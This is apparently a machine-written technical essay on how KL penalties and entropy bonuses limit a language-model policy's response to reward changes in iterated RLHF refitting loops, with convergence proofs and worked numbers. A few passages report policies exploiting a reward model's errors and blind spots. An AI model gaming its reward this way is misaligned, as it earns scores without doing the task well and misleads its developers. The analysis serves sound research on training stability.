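# KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions as limits on how sharply a policy responds to reward changes

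## Why a refitting loop needs a policy that responds smoothly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model.

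The reward model's scores are a stand-in for what people want, and a language model trained hard against them drifts toward answers that score well without being good. Two common remedies are to add a regularizer, a term or rule that limits how far training can move the language model, and to refit the reward model to fresh judgements of the new answers. Refitting creates a loop, because each reward model shapes the answers used to train the next one. Whether the loop settles depends on how much the language model changes in response to a small change in the reward, and regularizers are the obvious candidates for limiting that change.

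### Measuring a policy with two responses

A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The reward model gives each response a numerical reward. In the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers one response to the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

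The reference policy is the fixed starting point from which training measures departure, usually a frozen copy of the model before reinforcement learning. Let it give A and B 0.5 each. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference π_ref is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken under π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is zero when the two policies agree. It also depends on direction, so averaging under the reference instead gives 0.223 nats. A KL penalty makes the objective the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β is the penalty strength. With β = 0.1, moving from the reference to 0.8/0.2 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and incurs a penalty of 0.019.

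The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), measures how random it is without comparing it to a reference policy. It is 0 for a policy that always gives the same response, 0.500 for the 0.8/0.2 policy, and ln 2, about 0.693, for an even split. An entropy bonus adds α times the entropy to the reward, which, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, keeps the policy from collapsing early onto a single action. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that low entropy doesn't show that a model's continuations are right, only that they are predictable to the model itself.

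Total variation distance is a convenient measure for comparing an old policy with a new one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of responses. If the old policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5 each, the distance is 0.3. By Pinsker's inequality, it never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.310 here, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

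A policy is Lipschitz in the reward if, for any change in the reward function, large or small, the policy moves by at most a fixed multiple of Δ, the largest change in any response's reward. The policy's movement is measured by total variation distance, and the smallest multiple that works is its sensitivity constant. For example, suppose that raising only response A's reward by 0.1 moves the probabilities of A and B from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.48. The total variation distance is 0.02, which is 0.2 times Δ. If the distance never exceeds 0.2 times Δ for any other change in the reward function, the sensitivity constant is 0.2.

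### One turn of the loop

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives the refitting loop as an algorithm. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a set, and a judge marks the better one. The developers replace the old labels with the new ones or combine the two, then train a reward model on the result, starting from the same initial checkpoint each time. They then train the policy against the new reward model under a KL penalty, and that policy generates the responses for the next round.

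Wolf and colleagues ran four such turns with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The judge's scores improved from turn to turn, but most variants gained little after the third, and the policy still exploited the reward model's errors slightly after the fourth. Scores that level off are weak evidence that the loop is settling. We would expect them from a settling loop, but a loop could also produce them by moving between quite different policies that earn the same average score.

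### The condition for convergence

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) studied predictions that alter the thing they predict. For example, a bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the resulting data, the model may change again, and so on. They call a model performatively stable when retraining on the data that results from its use returns the same model. A reward model in a refitting loop also affects the data it is later trained on, because the policy adapts to its predictions of preferences and then supplies the next batch of data.

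In words, repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to the model, relative to how firmly the data pin the model down. As a formula:

ε < μ/ℓ

The left side, ε, is the sensitivity of the data distribution. If the reward model's parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

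On the right, μ is the strong convexity of the loss that the reward model minimizes when developers fit it. A loss with strong convexity μ rises by at least (μ/2)d² at distance d from its lowest point. When μ is large the loss is a steep bowl with a well-marked bottom; when μ is near zero the bottom is almost flat, and a slight tilt sends the minimum a long way. The smoothness ℓ is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the data change. Perdomo and colleagues require the same limit when the parameters change, but *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition with smoothness in the data alone. (The original letters are γ for μ and β for ℓ. That β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.)

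The proof is short enough to follow in outline. Take two reward models a distance d apart.

1. The data distributions they give rise to differ by at most εd.
2. At any fixed parameters, the slopes of the two fitting losses therefore differ by at most ℓεd.
3. A bowl with curvature of at least μ needs a shift of at most ℓεd/μ to cancel a difference in slope of that size, so the two refitted models lie at most (εℓ/μ)d apart.

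If the factor εℓ/μ is below 1, every turn of the loop brings the two models closer together. With a factor of 0.5, ten turns shrink the gap about a thousandfold. If one of the two is a stable model, which refitting leaves unchanged, the other must approach it. There can therefore be only one stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a one-parameter model to show that the threshold is exact. The model guesses θ, the outcome is then 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error. For this loss μ and ℓ are equal, so the threshold is 1. Retraining sets the next guess to the last outcome. Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1 they are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, growing without limit, and no stable guess exists. With ε = 1.5 there is a stable guess at −2, but retraining moves away from it, giving 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on.

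The threshold is exact only for the worst case. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues tried retraining with a single gradient step each round. It converged for small values of ε, although none of the values they tried met the theoretical cutoff for that method. A loop that violates the condition may therefore still converge, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. Restoring the guarantee by other means is hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a stable point can be PPAD-hard (at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a game), even when εℓ/μ is only slightly above 1.

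*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that if a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a random mixture of the models it has produced is stable. This requires no assumption about how the data respond. In RLHF, it would mean picking one of the past reward models at random and using the policy trained on it, though the reward models themselves might never settle. Getting a single reward model and a single policy that stop changing still requires something like the original condition.

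Strong convexity is an idealization for reward models. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and even a reward model that is linear in its parameters can have a loss that is not strongly convex. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so if the parameters allow such a shift, the loss is flat in that direction. A quadratic penalty on the parameters fixes the linear case, and Perdomo and colleagues used one in their simulation.

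Convergence also makes the outcome of training predictable, but not necessarily good. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse policies that exploit a reward model's blind spots, so that refitting the model on their outputs reinforces the errors they exploit. For linear reward models, they describe an equilibrium of this kind that is worse than the attainable one.

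### The jump at a tie

In a refitting loop, the sensitivity ε is the product of three rates: how fast the rewards change with the reward model's parameters, how fast the policy changes with the rewards, and how fast the data changes with the policy. A regularizer limits the second rate, so that a change in rewards moves the policy by at most the sensitivity constant times Δ. Without a regularizer, the second rate has no upper limit.

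Suppose responses A and B both have a reward of 1, and the policy always chooses the response with the highest reward, picking A in a tie. If refitting raises B's reward to 1.001, all the probability moves from A to B. The total variation distance is 1 for a reward change of 0.001, a ratio of 1,000. If refitting raised B's reward by only a millionth, the policy would move just as far and the ratio would be a million. The ratio has no upper bound, so the policy is not Lipschitz in the reward. Splitting ties evenly helps little, because *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when m responses tie and an arbitrarily small change favours one of them, an evenly split policy still jumps by (m − 1)/m, which is one half for two responses and approaches 1 as m grows. Xu argues that near-ties are common in language models, where many different chains of reasoning can earn the same reward.

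A jump like this can keep a refitting loop from ever settling. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the model's guess is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between guesses of 1 and 0, and no stable guess exists. A reward model could alternate in the same way if developers fitted it only to the latest data and it slightly overrated whichever of two responses was missing from those data. The policy would switch to the overrated response, and the new labels would correct that response's score. The reward model would then overrate the other response, and the policy would switch back.

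Wolf and colleagues applied the theorem to their own loop and drew the pessimistic conclusion for RLHF as a whole. They judged that the data distribution is generally not ε-sensitive for any ε, because small changes in the reward model can produce significant changes in the optimal policy. This remark, which they do not prove, is correct for a policy that maximizes reward alone. However, they also trained their own policy with a KL penalty of strength 0.0001, and the remark does not address what difference a penalty makes or how strong it would have to be to matter.

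Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, modelled people who change their features to get past a classifier, such as loan applicants facing a credit score. When everyone who responds strategically has perfect information and optimizes perfectly, the population's response to the classifier is discontinuous, and no stable classifier exists if any positive fraction of people do not respond strategically. When each person instead responds to a slightly noisy version of the classifier, the aggregate response is smooth and stable classifiers exist again. Regularizers that keep a policy partly random might similarly smooth its response to the reward. The KL-regularized optimum has a simple closed form, so this can be checked.

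### Five premises

The argument that regularizers make a refitting loop settle, and leave it worth running, needs five premises:

1. The exact optimum of the regularized objective is Lipschitz in the reward.
2. Training delivers that optimum, or something close enough to it to inherit the property.
3. Refitting changes the reward only a little wherever the policy can go, including on responses that are absent from the data.
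4. The sensitivity constant is small enough, given μ and ℓ, to bring the loop under the threshold.
5. At the regularization strength this takes, the policy still gains enough reward over the reference to justify the training.

The first premise is a matter of mathematics, and the second and third are largely matters of experiment. The last two are in tension. If the penalty were so strong that the policy never left the reference, the data would no longer depend on the reward model, which would satisfy the fourth premise, but the training would have achieved nothing.

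## The KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy

Without a regularizer, raising response B's reward from 1 to 1.001 moved all the probability from A to B. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 toward a reference policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, the same change moves a probability of only 0.0025. At a strength of 0.0001, which Wolf and colleagues used in their loop, it moves 0.49995, leaving B with almost all the probability. Both figures follow from a formula for the optimal policy. The formula also establishes the first premise for this regularizer, because it shows that the exact optimum is Lipschitz in the reward, with a constant of 1/(2β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

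### The optimal policy in closed form

Fix a prompt, and let r(y) be the reward of response y, where a response is a complete answer. (Rewards earned over several steps need separate treatment.) The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) finds the maximum by turning the whole objective into a single KL divergence.

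1. Let Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), a number that does not depend on π. Define the policy π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z.
3. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The last term is zero only at π = π\*, so π\* is the only maximizer, and the maximum value is β ln Z. The derivation assumes that the policy can take any set of probabilities and that training finds the maximum, which real training does only approximately.

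The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, A's probability under the optimal policy is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. The 0.8/0.2 policy from the earlier example is optimal at β = 0.72. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β and doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged.

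### The derivative is a covariance

Let refitting change the reward of each response y by δ(y), which lies between −Δ and Δ. To see how the policy responds, make the change gradually. At stage t, running from 0 to 1, the reward is r + tδ and the optimal policy is π_t. Differentiating the logarithm of the closed form gives

d/dt ln π_t(y) = [δ(y) − E_t(δ)]/β

The term E_t(δ), the average reward change under the current policy, comes from differentiating ln Z. A response therefore gains probability only if its reward rises by more than the average. The average of any quantity f(y) under the policy then changes at the rate

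d/dt E_t(f) = Cov_t(f, δ)/β

For example, let f be the length of an answer. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the reward changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Their covariance is then 2.5, so the average length initially rises by 25 tokens per unit of t at β = 0.1, and by 2.5 tokens at β = 1.

If only one response's reward changes, that response's probability changes at a rate of π(y)(1 − π(y))/β per unit of reward. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this case as a lemma. The rate is highest, at 1/(4β), when the response has a probability of one half. It is close to zero when the policy almost always or almost never gives that response.

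### Three bounds on one change of reward

Total variation distance concerns sets of responses, so take any set S and let p be its probability at stage t. Setting f to 1 on S and 0 elsewhere turns the covariance into

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × [average of δ on S − average of δ off S]/β

The product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The two averages differ by at most 2Δ, which happens when every reward in S rises by Δ and every other reward falls by Δ. So p changes at a rate of at most Δ/(2β), and over the whole change it moves by at most that amount. Since this holds for every set S,

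total variation distance ≤ Δ/(2β)

No smaller constant would work, because when two responses are equally likely and a very small change raises one reward and lowers the other, the movement is almost exactly Δ/(2β).

For larger changes the bound is loose, because it treats p(1 − p) as 1/4 throughout, although p can be one half only at one point along the way. The log-odds of S, ln[p/(1 − p)], are easier to follow. They change at a rate of at most 2Δ/β whatever the value of p, so the whole change shifts them by at most 2Δ/β. A shift of that size moves the probability furthest when it is centred on even odds, running from −Δ/β to Δ/β. Converting these log-odds back to probabilities gives

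total variation distance ≤ tanh(Δ/(2β))

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument for small values and levels off below 1. In *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, Cohen and Fausti (2023) proved a general version of the bound for any two probability distributions. The total variation distance between them is at most tanh(H/4), where H is the gap between the largest and smallest log-ratios of their probabilities, and some pairs attain this bound. For two KL-regularized optima, H is at most 2Δ/β.

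The third bound concerns single responses. Subtracting the logarithms of the old and new optima gives

ln[π_new(y)/π_old(y)] = δ(y)/β − ln(Z_new/Z_old)

Each term on the right lies between −Δ/β and Δ/β, so the log-probability of any response changes by at most 2Δ/β. This bound limits relative change, which matters for rare responses. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, a response with a probability of one in a million can become at most e², or 7.4, times as likely. With β = 0.01, the maximum factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. In that case, if the rare response's reward rises by 0.1 and the reward of every other response falls by 0.1, its probability goes from one in a million to 0.998.

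The table compares the bounds on total variation with a worked example in which two responses are equally likely under the old reward and refitting changes their rewards by −0.1 and +0.1.

| Penalty strength β | Movement from an even split | Largest possible movement, tanh(Δ/(2β)) | Linear bound, Δ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 5 |

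A policy split evenly between two responses is the most sensitive to a tiny reward change, but not to a large one, because neither response can gain more than 0.5 in probability. At β = 0.1, the largest shift occurs when the two probabilities start at 0.27 and 0.73 and end up reversed.

Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the linear bound is uninformative once Δ reaches 2β. At that point the tanh bound is 0.76, which still allows most of the probability to move. With Wolf and colleagues' penalty of 0.0001, the sensitivity constant is 5,000 and the linear bound is uninformative for any Δ of 0.0002 or more. Their doubt that small reward changes have small effects is therefore wrong in principle for a penalized optimum, but close to right at the penalty strength they used.

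### Why the reference and the number of responses drop out

The reference policy contributes ln π_ref(y) to the log-probability of each response. This term is the same before and after the reward changes, so it cancels when we compare the two policies' log-probabilities.

The bound does not depend on the number of responses because total variation considers only two outcomes at a time: a response is either in a given set or outside it. This is essential for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and a bound that allowed some fixed movement for each of them would be useless.

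The reference does affect how far the policy moves for a particular reward function. Suppose it gives response A probability 0.99 and response B 0.01, and the two have equal rewards. At β = 0.1, raising B's reward by 0.1 and lowering A's by 0.1 shifts 0.06 of probability from A to B, compared with 0.38 when the policy starts from an even split. But if B's reward already exceeds A's by 0.46, the optimal policy is an even split, and the same change shifts 0.38. The sensitivity constant must hold for every reward function, so a lopsided reference cannot lower it as long as at least two responses have nonzero probability.

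Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both the numerator of the closed form and Z by exp(c/β). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates a lemma from Rafailov and colleagues that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Refitting the reward model can therefore shift all the rewards together without changing the optimal policy.

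We can therefore replace Δ in all three bounds with half the gap between the largest and smallest reward changes. If refitting raises A's reward by 4.9 and B's by 5.1, Δ is 5.1, but half the gap is 0.1 and the policy moves exactly as in the table. If all the changes lie between 0 and Δ, half the gap is at most Δ/2, so we can use Δ/2 in place of Δ in each limit on the total variation distance or the log-ratio.

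### The same constant from strong convexity

A second proof shows which property of the penalty limits how much the policy changes when the reward changes. Let π be the optimal policy for the old reward and π′ the optimal policy for the new one.

1. By the identity J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), the old objective is higher at π than at π′ by β KL(π′ ‖ π). The new objective is higher at π′ than at π by β KL(π ‖ π′).
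2. Adding the two differences cancels the penalties toward the reference and leaves Σ [π′(y) − π(y)] δ(y) = β [KL(π′ ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π′)].
3. Write T for the total variation distance between π and π′. The left side is at most 2TΔ. By Pinsker's inequality each divergence is at least 2T², so the right side is at least 4βT². Hence T ≤ Δ/(2β).

Pinsker's inequality amounts to strong convexity of the KL penalty, the same property that the convergence condition requires of the reward model's loss. The penalty's curvature limits how far a change in reward can shift the optimal policy, which is an instance of a general duality in convex analysis. The best attainable value, β ln Z, is the convex conjugate of the penalty as a function of the reward, and its gradient is the optimal policy. Because the penalty is strongly convex, that gradient is Lipschitz.

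The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal. Some methods penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages the log-ratio under the reference. This penalty forces the policy to keep some probability on everything the reference can produce, so it seems more cautious than the opposite direction. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the optimal policy under this penalty as π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where c makes the probabilities sum to 1.

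Suppose the penalty is reversed and β = 1, the reference gives responses A and B probability 0.001 each and C 0.998, and their rewards are 10, 10 and 0. The optimal policy then gives A and B 0.45 each. Raising A's reward by 0.001 and lowering B's by the same amount moves A to 0.62 and B to 0.28, a total variation distance of 0.17. With the usual direction and the same β, the distance could not exceed 0.0005. The reversed penalty curves very little in directions that move probability between responses that are rare under the reference. Its sensitivity constant therefore depends on the reference and grows without limit as the reference probabilities of such responses shrink.

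### The constant for softmax

When the reference is uniform, the optimal policy is the softmax of r/β. For any other reference that gives every response some probability, the optimal policy is still a softmax, but with β ln π_ref(y) added to the reward of each response y. Because the reference is fixed, this term does not alter reward changes, so results about softmax still apply.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that in every ℓp norm, the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2, or 1/(2β) with a penalty strength of β. These norms measure the size of a list of numbers in different ways. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. Many earlier papers had used a constant of 1 for the ℓ2 norm, and one had reported 1/4.

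The proof starts from the matrix of derivatives at β = 1. If s_i is the probability of response i, the matrix has s_i(1 − s_i) on the diagonal and −s_i s_j elsewhere. The absolute values in row or column i sum to 2s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most 1/2. The matrix's ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are therefore at most 1/2, and an interpolation inequality extends this bound to the norms in between.

Nair also applied small random changes to the inputs of softmax functions inside existing models. The ratio of output change to input change reached 0.4999 for attention scores in the language model GPT-2. For an untrained policy in CartPole, a simple balancing task, it reached 1.9996 at a setting equivalent to β = 0.25, where the limit is 2. These experiments show that inputs from real networks can come very close to the limit, but they did not measure how a policy changes when developers retrain it on a new reward.

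Nair's theorem and the total variation bound share the constant 1/(2β), but they are different statements. Nair's theorem uses the same norm for the reward change and the policy change, whereas the refitting loop needs a bound on total variation, which is half the ℓ1 norm, in terms of the largest reward change. The ℓ∞ version limits the change in any single probability, but many small changes could still add up to a large one. The ℓ1 version limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability, but in terms of the sum of the absolute changes in reward. If 1,000 responses each change in reward by Δ, the ℓ1 version allows a total variation distance of up to 250Δ/β, which is 500 times the bound derived from the covariance.

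### The exponential mechanism

The same policy has long been used in differential privacy, a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. A randomized algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. (This ε is unrelated to the sensitivity of the data distribution in the convergence condition.) The exponential mechanism, the best-known way to choose one option from a list privately, picks option y with probability proportional to exp(εu(y)/(2Δ)), where u(y) is the option's score and Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score.

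If the scores are rewards and β = 2Δ/ε, the exponential mechanism is the KL-regularized optimum with a uniform reference. Its privacy guarantee, ε = 2Δ/β, is the bound on log-probability ratios. Privacy requires that the choice depend little on any one record, just as a refitting loop requires that the policy depend little on any small change in the reward.

Two results from privacy research also apply here. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (Durfee and Rogers, 2019) shows that the exponential mechanism's log-ratios all lie in an interval of width ε, whereas differential privacy alone would allow them to range from −ε to ε. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) uses this narrower interval to show that the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is at most ε²/8, a quarter of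 the standard bound.

The policy's KL divergence is therefore at most Δ²/(2β²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most Δ/(2β), which is the same as the linear bound. The standard figure would have given a bound twice as large.

The KL bound also limits the harm from an inaccurate reward model. If every reward is within Δ of its true value, the policy trained on the inaccurate rewards falls short of the best regularized objective by at most β times the KL bound, or Δ²/(2β), so halving Δ divides this limit by four. By a related argument, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, if rewards are bounded, the set of candidate reward functions is finite and the reference policy covers the relevant responses.

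### How much one changed label can matter

*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made the connection with RLHF explicit. Its first lemma extends the exponential mechanism's privacy guarantee to an arbitrary reference policy. If changing one record shifts each reward by at most Δ, a response sampled from the KL-regularized optimum is 2Δ/β-differentially private.

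The second part of the lemma covers rewards that are stable on only some responses. If Δ bounds the reward changes on those responses, and the policy picks the others with a total probability of at most δ₀, the guarantee still holds up to an additive error of δ₀ exp(2Δ/β) in the probabilities. The rewards of rare responses can therefore change by any amount, as long as those responses stay rare under both the old and the new reward. The lemma doesn't cover the response whose probability rose from one in a million to 0.998, because it did not stay rare. To keep poorly covered responses rare, Zhang and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of the reward estimate.

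Their theorem for RLHF describes how a single preference label affects the fitted reward model and, through it, the final policy. It assumes that the reward is linear in d known features of the prompt and response, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a parameter vector of length at most B. The developers fit the parameters to n comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

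The theorem also needs a coverage assumption. The two responses in a comparison differ by some vector in feature space, and these differences must vary enough in every direction. In the least-covered direction, their squared components must add up to at least n/(k₁d), where k₁ is a constant. Changing one label then changes the log-probability of any response by at most

(2 + 2e^(2B)) k₁d/(nβ)

With B = 1, k₁ = 1, d = 100, n = 100,000 and β = 0.1, this comes to about 0.17, so changing one annotator's choice makes no response more than 1.18 times as likely.

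The figure is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The proof leaves out the factor of 2 from the lemma, and it assumes the difference between two feature vectors has length at most 1, although the stated assumptions allow lengths up to 2. Correcting both raises 0.17 to 0.67, and 1.18 to about 2.

The bound depends more on its assumptions than on the factor of four. Since differences between feature vectors have length at most 2, k₁ can never be below 1/4, so k₁ = 1 already requires comparisons spread quite evenly over all 100 directions. If no comparison varies in some direction, the bound is infinite. The bound also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. With B = 3 instead of 1, the stated formula gives 8.1, which allows a response to become more than 3,000 times as likely.

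The privacy guarantee is also limited to one sampled response, and T samples multiply the bound by T. This matters less for a refitting loop because the convergence condition concerns the distribution of a single data point, and a comparison contains only two responses.

However, one iteration of the loop changes far more than one label. The bounds for single label changes add up, so by the stated formula ten changed labels allow a shift of 1.7 in log-probability. A thousand labels, 1% of the data, allow a shift of 168, which is too large to be a practical limit. The theorem also covers only changes in which of two responses the annotator preferred, with the prompts and responses fixed, whereas the loop collects new responses.

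## Entropy bonuses and decisions made in sequence

For a single choice, an entropy bonus gives the same sensitivity constant as a KL penalty, with the temperature α in place of β. But a language model makes a long series of choices, one for each token. Over a series, the constant can grow with the number of steps, and one common way of adding the bonus gives no such constant.

### A KL penalty toward the uniform policy

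Suppose there are N possible actions, and let u be the uniform policy, which gives each a probability of 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ u) = Σ π(a) ln[N π(a)] = ln N − H(π)

An entropy bonus αH(π) therefore equals the constant α ln N minus a KL penalty of strength α toward the uniform policy. In a one-step decision, the constant does not affect which policy is optimal, so the earlier results carry over. The optimal policy is the softmax of r/α, and a reward change moves it by at most Δ/(2α) in total variation.

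The constant does matter when the policy can decide how many steps to take, because each extra step can add up to α ln N to the return. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln N is 10.8. At α = 0.1, one more token can therefore add up to 1.08, which is more than the reward for a correct answer when answers are scored from 0 to 1. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) compared the two versions on Atari games and found that the constant made a large difference, since it encourages longer episodes. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out the same problem for language models, which can raise their total entropy by writing longer responses.

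### The soft Bellman equation

In text generation, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Each step earns a reward R(s, a) and a bonus αH, where H is the entropy of the policy at that state. Rewards and bonuses t steps ahead are weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, counting later entropy bonuses as well as rewards. Choosing an action is then the one-step problem again, with Q in place of the reward. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), and the best attainable value of the state is α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α). Substituting that value into the definition of Q gives the soft Bellman equation:

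Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[α ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α)]

Here s′ is the next state, the sum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the expectation is over any randomness in the environment's response. The ordinary Bellman equation uses a maximum over a′ instead of the logarithm of a sum. *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) gives the corresponding optimal policy for any fixed reference distribution over actions, so the argument below also covers a KL penalty at each step.

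Xu uses this equation to bound the change in the policy when every reward changes by at most Δ.

1. If every action value at a state changes by at most c, the logarithmic expression changes by at most c. Adding c to all the values raises it by exactly c, and raising any one value never lowers it.
2. Let D be the largest change in any action value. By the soft Bellman equation, D is at most Δ + γD, and so at most Δ/(1 − γ).
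3. At each state the policy is a softmax of Q/α, so the one-step bound limits its movement to D/(2α).

Together these steps give, at every state,

total variation distance ≤ Δ/(2α(1 − γ))

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 500, compared with 5 for a single choice. The extra factor of 100 is the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and the policy can actually be that much more sensitive to reward changes. Suppose two actions are equally valuable, and refitting raises every reward that follows the first by Δ and lowers every reward that follows the second by Δ. Their values move in opposite directions by Δ/(1 − γ) each, and for small Δ the policy moves by almost exactly the bound.

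The second step would hold without any bonus, since Xu shows that the optimal action values of an unregularized policy also change by at most Δ/(1 − γ). The jump at a tie comes from the last step, which the bonus smooths.

Xu's theorem allows for several reward models, such as one for mathematics and one for safety, combined using weights that depend on the state. Δ is then the largest change in any of the reward models. The weights must stay fixed while the reward models change, so the theorem does not cover a system that relearns how to combine its rewards.

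The bound also applies to each token choice separately. Small changes in the distribution at successive tokens can add up, so for texts of T tokens, the total variation distance between the distributions of whole texts could be as much as T times the per-token bound. This matters for a refitting loop because people usually compare whole responses.

### When length matters

The horizon factor disappears when the reward model scores only the finished text and the training objective adds up the token penalties without discounting. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the expected sum of the token-level KL penalties is the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole texts. The objective is then the same as for a single choice among complete texts, and total variation over whole texts is at most Δ/(2β), regardless of their length. The same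 limit applies to each token choice, because no action value can change by more than Δ. Undiscounted entropies add up in the same way, so the limit for an entropy bonus is Δ/(2α).

If the reward model scores every token and each score can change by up to Δ, the total reward of a T-token text can change by up to TΔ, so the bound for whole texts becomes TΔ/(2β). For 500 tokens, changes of 0.001 per token can add up to 0.5. At β = 0.1 the linear bound is then 2.5, which is uninformative. The factor of T is a worst case, since changes that alternate in sign would largely cancel.

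With a single final reward and an undiscounted penalty, an environment that responds randomly, such as a user in a conversation, does not bring back the horizon factor. However, the closed form no longer holds for whole conversations, because the policy cannot change the probabilities of the user's replies.

For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to ask question A or question B. After A, the conversation earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the reply. After B, it always earns 0.5. Applying the closed form to whole conversations at β = 0.1 would give A a probability of 0.987, because the formula would also make the favourable reply more likely. The true optimum gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, since their expected rewards are equal.

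The bound still holds because averaging over the user's replies cannot enlarge a change in value. Every action value still changes by at most Δ, so the policy's distribution at each choice moves by at most Δ/(2β). The proof from strong convexity gives the same limit for whole conversations, because the distributions over conversations that the policy can produce form a convex set and the probabilities of the user's replies cancel from the KL divergence.

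### Two things called an entropy bonus

Xu's theorem requires the entropy of later steps to count as part of the return, the total that each action is chosen to increase. Schulman and colleagues call this the "proper" form. In the "naive" form, each update encourages entropy at the current step but ignores how the action affects entropy later. On Atari, with a coefficient of 0.01, the proper form performed as well as the naive one or possibly better. It is therefore hard to tell from scores which form a system uses, even though the two can differ greatly in their sensitivity to the reward.

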